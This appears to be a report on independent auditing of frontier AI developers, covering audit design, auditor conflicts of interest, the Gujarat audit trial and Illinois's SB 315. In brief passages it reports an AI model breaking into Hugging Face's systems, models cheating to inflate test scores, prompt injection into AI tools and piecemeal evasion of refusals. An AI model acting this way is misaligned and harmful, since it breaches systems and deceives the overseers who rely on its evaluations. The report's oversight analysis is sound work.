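Brundage and colleagues warn of four kinds of abstraction error, in which people mistake a finding about one part for a finding about the whole. Even a valid test can lead to these errors.

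"Portfolio blindness" is the term for an auditor examining the most visible or best-behaved model and overlooking a riskier one. Developers keep many models, including research models, early versions for business partners, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. A finding about the main product may be true, but it is a mistake to treat it as typical of the others. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 was unreleased, so even an excellent audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed it.

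Configuration drift means that the software around a model changes after the audit, while the model itself stays the same. A developer might connect a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. Even a small change can alter how easily people can misuse the system. Audit results may also fail to apply on the day of the audit if the auditor examines a test version with different settings from the one customers use.

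Behavior that is safe in each individual test can also add up to something unsafe. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer a series of innocent-looking questions in separate chats, and a user could combine the answers. Or it might behave well in conversation and badly as an agent that uses many tools over several hours. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that testing a model alone gives a false picture of how safe it will be as an agent. An auditor who looks only at the model can also be too pessimistic, because strong controls can keep a system fairly safe even if the model has alarming abilities.

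The last error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public service well, with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while leaving the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. The risk is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues note that intruders have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

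An audit of the whole company would reduce all four errors, but it would take longer and cost more. An auditor can still report honestly on a narrower audit if they also state what they assumed about the systems left out.

### How long a finding lasts

Test results go out of date faster than findings about how a company is run, so Brundage and colleagues propose three schedules. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as settings and model behaviour.

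Under one proposal, certificates would lapse or drop to a lower grade automatically when something important changes, and each certificate would define which changes require a new assessment. Information security and aviation already use versions of this rule, but the AI field has not agreed on how large a change must be to trigger it. If the rule is too strict, a certificate could lapse with every update. If it is too loose, customers will rely on a certificate that no longer applies to the system they are using.

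A finding can also go out of date even if the model and its software stay the same. Users discover better ways to prompt the model, and computing power gets cheaper, so an ordinary criminal may later be able to afford what only a rich organisation could during the test. Comparisons with other models go out of date even faster. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could handle had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold in a year. A statement that no available model can carry out a certain kind of attack therefore needs a date.

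Some problems appear only after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, which pre-deployment tests may miss. Attackers also adapt. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* also reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, misuse and gradual changes in behaviour. Many customers would therefore not notice if an earlier finding no longer held.

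### What the public hears

Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people think auditors promise and what they do promise. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but much of the public believes that a clean audit means there is no fraud. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

The gap is likely to be wider for AI because most people have some idea of what a company's accounts are, but few know what a red team or a model checkpoint is. The table gives typical examples of the gap.

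| What a reader may hear | What the examiner can say |
|---|---|
| "The model won't help build weapons." | It refused all n requests of this kind. If it failed at a rate above 3/n, that would be an unlikely result. |
| "The model can't carry out this attack." | Our testers did not get it to do so with these tools and this budget. |
| "The company passed its audit." | We found no serious failing in the areas we examined, using the records we saw. |
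| "The product is certified." | This configuration met this standard on this date. |

AISI words its findings carefully. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, but it specifies that this holds in its own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, for tasks similar to those in its collection. A newspaper would probably leave out these conditions, and omitting any of them would make the claim broader than the evidence supports.

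AISI is also cautious about its own checks. Its staff read test records by hand to look for models that inflated their scores by cheating, but AISI writes only that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated without being caught. It can't be certain, because its reviewers could have missed successful cheating.

Clear wording helps but will not close the gap by itself, because companies want short, favourable statements for their advertising and customers want to know whether they can use the product. Requiring the scope, date and level of assurance to be printed next to any public mention of an audit would at least make the limits harder to leave out.

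### Whether certificates give false comfort

Some critics conclude that certification could make people less safe, because a certificate may cover the dangers that are easy to test and leave out the serious ones, yet still make people less cautious. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports careful outside assessment, but its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, or do more to protect AI companies than people. The paper cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

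Developers may also learn to satisfy the auditor's criteria without reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must meet a target start to neglect its purpose. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse the exact requests in a certification test and change little else.

The earlier invented figures show how false comfort can do harm. Suppose a customer's monitoring would prevent half the harm from a developer's failing. With a 10 per cent chance of a failing and no audit, the remaining risk is equivalent to a 5 per cent chance of the full harm. If the customer stops monitoring after a clean report, the risk rises to 8.6 per cent with the weak audit and falls only slightly, to 4.5 per cent, with the better one. If the customer keeps monitoring, the better audit cuts the risk to about 2.2 per cent. The objection is therefore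 correct about certificates that replace other precautions, but much weaker against certificates used alongside them.

Defenders of testing and auditing reply that a limited finding can still improve a decision. Kaur compares such findings to the results of drug trials. Regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Medical researchers and regulators kept using trials, but learned to calculate how much each one could show and to require larger ones where necessary.

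Tests that find no failures are strong evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a failure make a failure rate of 1 per cent almost 14 times less plausible relative to a rate of 0.5 per cent. The same result makes a rate of 0.1 per cent only 1.3 times less plausible relative to 0.05 per cent. A company can learn a lot about whether a customer-service assistant often gives abusive answers from a few hundred well-chosen trials.

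The evidence needed before relying on a developer depends on how much worse it would be to trust one with a serious failing than to turn away a sound one. In the invented example, nine in ten developers are sound, so relying on one without an audit makes sense if wrongly trusting it would do less than nine times as much harm as wrongly turning it away. A clean report from the better audit raises that limit to about 21 times, and one from the weaker audit to about 11. Either report may be enough for a tool that drafts advertisements, but neither is nearly enough for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

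A certificate's assurance level roughly indicates how much the audit could have detected. Its date lets the reader judge whether the finding still applies, and its stated conditions let a customer check whether they cover its own use. With these details, rather than a plain pass or fail, a hospital could have grounds to accept a certificate for a model that summarises notes and still demand new tests before letting the same model order drugs.

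Grading does not make a test useful if the test cannot detect the danger in question. Kaur calculates that if testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a harm occurs at a given rate, rather than at half that rate, unless the given rate is at least about one in 72,000 uses. Some catastrophic misuse may be rarer than that, though nobody has good figures. For such dangers, Kaur wants developers to state openly that clean test results cannot certify the model, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

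## Who pays, chooses and supervises the auditor

An auditor that finds a serious failing at an AI developer has to report it, but can lose future work by doing so, because the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. This arrangement is normal in other industries too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hires its auditor directly.

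### How a client can influence its auditor

The most obvious pressure on an auditor is the need for repeat business. An auditor who writes an unfavourable report may lose next year's fee, and other clients may hear about it. Without threatening anyone, a client can ask several firms how they would treat a doubtful point and hire the most accommodating one. Accountants call this opinion shopping, and it means that a reputation for leniency attracts clients.

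Research on credit ratings supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

A client can also get a favourable report, even when everyone reports honestly, if the contract leaves out the parts of the company most likely to fail the audit. An audit firm that also sells advice to its client has more income to lose, and if it helped design the client's safeguards, it will be judging its own work.

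People also move between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who recently left a developer may go easy on former colleagues. The temptation to be lenient is strong in AI because few people have the necessary skills. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that the companies due for auditing often lure these people away with lucrative offers.

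An auditor's dependence on access matters even when the developer doesn't pay the auditor. METR took no payment for investigating how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it will need OpenAI's permission to see the next unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk.

Giving auditors more access can also make them less independent. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30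 AI companies and expects that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and go to staff drinks on Fridays, will struggle to criticise people who have almost become friends.

Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million unexplained documents are as useless as none. Both points are convincing, but they conflict, because auditors have to spend time with a company's staff to understand how it works, and the more time they spend, the harder it becomes to judge the company as a stranger would.

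Most of these pressures can influence an auditor without bribery or even bad faith. An honest auditor has to make many close judgements and may settle most of them in the client's favour without noticing.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to reduce these pressures comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. To keep auditors honest, the regulator recertified them every two years, did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify those who cheated. But an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

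Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
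- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees (about $1,050) per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also back-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

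| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid, and how much on average | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

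Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Many of the invented figures were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the experiment.

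The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28 per cent cut in emissions. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

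Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The researchers attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. More honest audits changed the plants' behaviour only where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not varied it at random. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could keep a higher fee without improving their work if nobody checked it, and back-checks would achieve little if plants could still choose the most lenient firm. The researchers tentatively estimate the costs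 at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They caution that the effects might weaken after two years, for instance if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. Gujarat nevertheless adopted the reform across the state in 2015, with software that assigns the auditors at random.

The trial is strong evidence that the same auditors will report differently when their incentives change, but weaker evidence about how to arrange AI audits. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney as the auditor and compare both readings with a legal limit. An AI auditor often has to judge whether a company's argument is convincing, and two honest auditors may disagree about that.

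### Enron, Wirecard and the reforms that followed

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in outside partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Several of Enron's senior finance staff had previously worked at Andersen. After investigators took an interest in Enron, Andersen employees shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and it lost almost all its business. It did not recover, although the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

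Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and limits the partner in charge of an audit to five years in a row. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the audit firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, rather than the company's managers. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of public companies.

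The company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its financial statements up to 2018, although journalists and investors had been raising doubts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not asked a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for the company. KPMG, a rival firm, had reported in April 2020 after a special investigation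 that it could not verify much of Wirecard's business.

Germany tightened its rules in 2021. Public-interest companies, which include listed companies, banks and insurers, must now change their audit firm after ten years. The law also further restricts auditors' consulting work and increases their liability for mistakes. In 2023 the German audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

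Enron better illustrates a financial conflict of interest, because Andersen earned such large fees from it for services other than auditing. Wirecard's auditor failed more clearly by accepting the client's evidence when it could have asked a bank. An AI auditor who relies on a developer's written answers could make the same mistake, even if someone else pays the fee.

### What American inspectors still find

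The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence. Their most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits in which they judged that the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, where inspectors found deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits, the PCAOB (2026) points out that such a finding does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

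The combined deficiency rate of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26 per cent in the 2023 inspections to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports much higher 2025 rates for the next two firms, 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton. Inspectors found fault with 66 per cent of the audits of brokerage firms they selected, down from more than 75 per cent the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

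These percentages probably do not apply to audits in general. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, explains that inspectors focus on selected audits and areas of risk, so the results may not be representative or comparable between firms and years. Still, more than two decades after Enron, a supervisor with legal powers and annual inspections found that two large firms had too little evidence in a third of the audits it examined.

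The Big Four's sudden improvement has also raised doubts about their supervisor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the chance of random variation producing the latest fall is 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent, not 8. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, first before the board and then before the SEC. The article suggests that the board, the SEC or both removed findings the inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

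Some evidence suggests that audits really did improve, though it comes from the PCAOB, the organisation whose rigour is in question. In 2025, before the new chairman arrived, the PCAOB's acting chair said he expected deficiency rates to fall again (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). In October 2026, its staff reported better audits at a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

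Enforcement has declined. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases about audits in 2025 before its previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the firms improved or the supervisor became more lenient, because the law keeps most of the inspection process confidential. A supervisor of AI auditors would face the same suspicion unless it could explain large changes in its findings.

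### Who would choose and pay an AI auditor

**Random assignment** would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. A public body could draw a name from a list of qualified firms, as Gujarat's software does. The developer would then have to show its most sensitive files to a firm that it did not choose and that might know little about its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books, and this applies even more to a company that trains frontier models. The developer could be allowed to object for stated reasons, such as an auditor's ties to a competitor. The list would need to be reasonably long, because a draw from two or three firms would keep selecting the same ones.

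**Pooled funding** would stop the auditor's income from depending on the client's satisfaction. The money could come from a levy on developers, a fund run by a regulator, insurers, or businesses that use AI in sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress towards alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026. They would not allow the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, the second-highest of their assurance levels.

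If each of the six companies in the White House accord had one AAL-2 audit a year, at $1 million or more per audit, the pool would need at least $6 million a year. Deciding who controls the pool is harder, because whoever does can also influence the audits. Insurers are attractive candidates because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for ordinary losses from using AI, not for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer would have little reason to pay for audits that look for disasters its policies exclude.

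In **back-checks**, a second auditor would repeat a random selection of audits without warning. Repeating one in five AAL-1 audits in full would add a fifth to their average cost, or $60,000 to $120,000 by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Developers would also have to keep a copy of the model and records that the first auditor examined, because the product might have changed before the second auditor arrived.

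Back-checks may deter dishonest auditors less in a small market. If a supervisor repeats one audit in five, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked. The chance is only 36 per cent for an auditor who has two clients and files a false report on each. A supervisor of AI auditors would therefore need to check a larger share of audits than Gujarat did, or impose heavier penalties.

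### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and the shortage of auditors

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to apply. The auditor states who paid for the work, what other business it has with the client and what the client could veto, so readers can decide how much to trust the report. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and it helps expert readers more than busy customers.

Other professions also limit how much of an audit firm's annual fees may come from one client, usually to 10 or 15 per cent. Such a limit would be difficult to apply in frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks. At 10 per cent, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten of them as clients, all paying about the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other kinds of work. Large accounting firms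 could meet the limit easily, but a specialised nonprofit might not.

**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move from a developer to its auditor, or vice versa. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer and keep people from auditing their own recent work. But a researcher who may not join any company she has audited gives up some of the best-paid jobs in her field, so audit firms would have to offer more to recruit her.

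Critics of strict independence object that it excludes the people who know most. Many experts on frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, and many hold shares in one, which they may not be able to sell quickly if the company is private. A team without any of these people might be impartial and still overlook the main danger.

The shortage of auditors strengthens this objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues thought these organisations and their networks could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but not if every developer wanted the highest. Chiodo told Krywko that an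 audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand.

One compromise is to apply different rules to different members of the audit team. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the lead auditor could not own shares in the client directly, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the developer could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but could not lead the audit. A firm might try to evade this by appointing a lead auditor in name only and having the former employee do the work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would discourage that, and there is evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results.

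The compromise answers most of the objection, because an audit team needs inside knowledge but the person who writes its conclusion can get that knowledge from colleagues. Even a narrow exclusion would still be a drawback when only a few dozen people in the world understand a particular technique.

Recruiting more people would make strict rules more practical. Miles Brundage and colleagues want to train academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. Brundage also described to Kahn "dream teams" of people from accounting firms, companies that test computer security, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Such a team would depend less on the developers' former employees, but someone would have to coordinate it and take responsibility when its members disagreed.

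### Accreditation and legal protection

**Accreditation** would let customers check an auditor's competence without judging it themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality-control systems. People without a qualification could still work on audits in limited roles.

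Examiners might test whatever is easiest to write down. AI changes quickly, so a syllabus could be out of date before the first candidates passed. Expensive requirements would also favour large firms used to paperwork over small groups good at finding problems.

The White House accord does not define an auditor. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which already sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses, so a stricter definition could exclude some of the firm's competitors. There is still a case for a stricter definition, because under a vague one, two developers could hire auditors of very different quality and claim to have kept the same promise. Her commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of any accreditation scheme, especially if it gives more weight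 to experience in traditional auditing than to skill in testing models. Desai says that neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

**Legal protection** is meant for auditors who act in good faith. A developer might sue an auditor over a critical report that drove away customers or lowered the developer's share price. Auditing firms are much smaller than the companies they examine, and a single lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned from the audit, so they may refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it. Developers may also suspend the accounts of researchers who test public models without an invitation, for breaking the terms of use.

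Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a law that protects auditors and researchers who follow recognised good practice, report problems responsibly and do not misuse what they learn. If the protection is too broad, victims of a failure that the audit should have caught might have no right to compensation from either the developer or a careless auditor. Developers can offer some of this protection without a law by promising in writing not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith testing, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

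### A supervisor for AI auditors

Someone would have to run the random draws, manage the pool, arrange the back-checks and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The nonprofit could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their credentials, and a government would give final approval to its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with AI companies for experts.

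They also suggest ways to keep the supervisor independent. A significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. The supervisor would have several sources of money, and several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it.

The PCAOB's recent history supports this last idea. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects. But the SEC approves its budget and appoints its board, and a change of government was enough to transform it. Ellis (2026) calls it a "defanged US audit watchdog". A supervisor that answered to several governments would be harder to capture, but it would take longer to set up because those governments would first have to agree on its powers and on how much each could learn about the others' AI companies.

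The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify outside auditors, but its three founders are frontier developers. If they also controlled its board and budget, the audited companies would together decide who was qualified to audit them. Each company would have somewhat less freedom to choose a lenient auditor, but the founders as a group could still exclude a strict one. The authority would be more credible if most of its board members had no ties to the developers and it published its reasons for rejecting an auditor.

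### What exists by late 2026

AVERI, Brundage's institute, researches audit standards and campaigns for policies that would encourage audits, but it has no power over auditors. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. None of the funders that Kahn lists is a frontier developer, though AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of such companies. One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, would benefit if audits became common, because it sells insurance against AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with.

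Eight organisations in the United States and Britain founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, including METR, SecureBio, AVERI, RAND (a research institute) and Transluce (a nonprofit AI lab). Besides the disclosures about scope and access, the forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider the payment rule necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still worry about the next contract. The forum can set terms for its members to request, but it cannot make a developer accept them. METR, for example, still had to accept Anthropic's veto over its review in early 2026.

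Standards bodies have made the most progress on certifying how companies manage AI. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. It covers matters such as auditors' competence and impartiality, and national accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise. Meeting the standard shows that an auditor can assess a company's policies and procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, but not that they can elicit dangerous abilities from a frontier model.

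The remedies closest to the Gujarat reform are the least developed. Illinois has written independence rules into its audit law, but the six companies in the White House accord still choose and pay their own auditors.

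## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement starts in 2028. California and New York have similar laws without an audit requirement. The European Union asks for outside testing of models in a code of practice. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

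### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only for "large frontier developers." Such a company has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by training an existing model further.

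The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Low sales of its own would not exempt xAI from the audit, for example, because it belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue also counts.

The revenue test exempts a young company with a huge model and few customers. Such a company must still publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, but nobody audits the company. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, and Desai warns that audits too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company with modest revenue could train a very capable one.

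The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Its main duties apply from 1 January 2028 and require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

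### What the auditor has to check

Law firms describe the scope of Illinois's required audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditor evaluates substantial compliance with the Act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions only the Act's framework requirements. The statute requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers more than the framework but less than the whole Act.

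Section 10 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and must not make materially false statements about such risks. Other sections require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. The auditor does not have to check compliance with those other sections or test a model.

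The audit's result will depend heavily on the framework, which the developer writes. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models used internally. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. But Illinois doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer that chooses a very lax threshold for cyberattacks could in principle receive a favourable report.

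The legislature did define which dangers the framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
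- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

These limits are far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims. An auditor in Illinois could therefore object to a framework that did not cover an attack with 200 victims, even if the developer defined severe harm more narrowly.

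The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a small lapse need not lead to a negative finding. An evaluation that finished three days late, as one of Anthropic's did in the first year of its policy, would probably not matter. The Act does not define "substantially complied", and two careful auditors might disagree about how serious a lapse it allows.

### Who may do the audit

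An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Greenberg Traurig summarizes this as requiring auditors to have demonstrated that expertise themselves, which is stricter than the text. Under the text, an accounting firm that has worked with specialists could qualify.

A small group of skilled testers might have more trouble with another rule, which requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of frontier AI lack the large body of such standards that financial auditors have, so they will have to adapt older standards or help write new ones before 2028. The Act does not require accreditation or create a list of approved auditors, so in practice the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

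The Illinois General Assembly's rules also bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. An audit firm therefore may not audit a developer if it owns shares in that developer or if the developer has invested in it. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result.

Under these rules, a developer in Illinois still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed. The Act does not limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer, and it does not expressly stop the firm from selling the developer other services. The Act does not define "financial interest", though a court might decide that a large consulting contract is one. For individual members of an audit team, the Act relies on disclosure, requiring the report to name them and state their conflicts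 of interest.

### Access to the developer's records

Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to see the developer's records, a right METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's safety claims. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act.

The extent of this right is less clear. "Materials" plainly includes test logs and internal memos, but it may not include a model without its safeguards, or time with the staff who ran the tests. The Act has no procedure for settling disputes about what is necessary. A developer that withheld important records might be liable for failing to have an audit "as required", but only the state's Attorney General could bring that case.

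The developer may also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may require auditors to read files on its premises and prevent them from taking notes or keeping copies. Some of these rules are sensible, because a leaked description of a model's weak points could help an attacker. But an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding months later, and a second auditor could hardly check the first one's work. It would be better to let auditors keep their working papers on a secure computer at the developer's office, and the Act does not prevent this.

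### What the report must contain

The auditor's report has to include:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts
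- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

The assessment of internal controls could be the most revealing part of the audit. It must cover how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance, so the auditor can judge whether they have real authority. For example, an auditor might find that Anthropic follows its policy and still criticise how many roles the company gives its Responsible Scaling Officer.

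The signature makes a named person answerable for the findings on compliance and controls. It does not certify that any model is safe.

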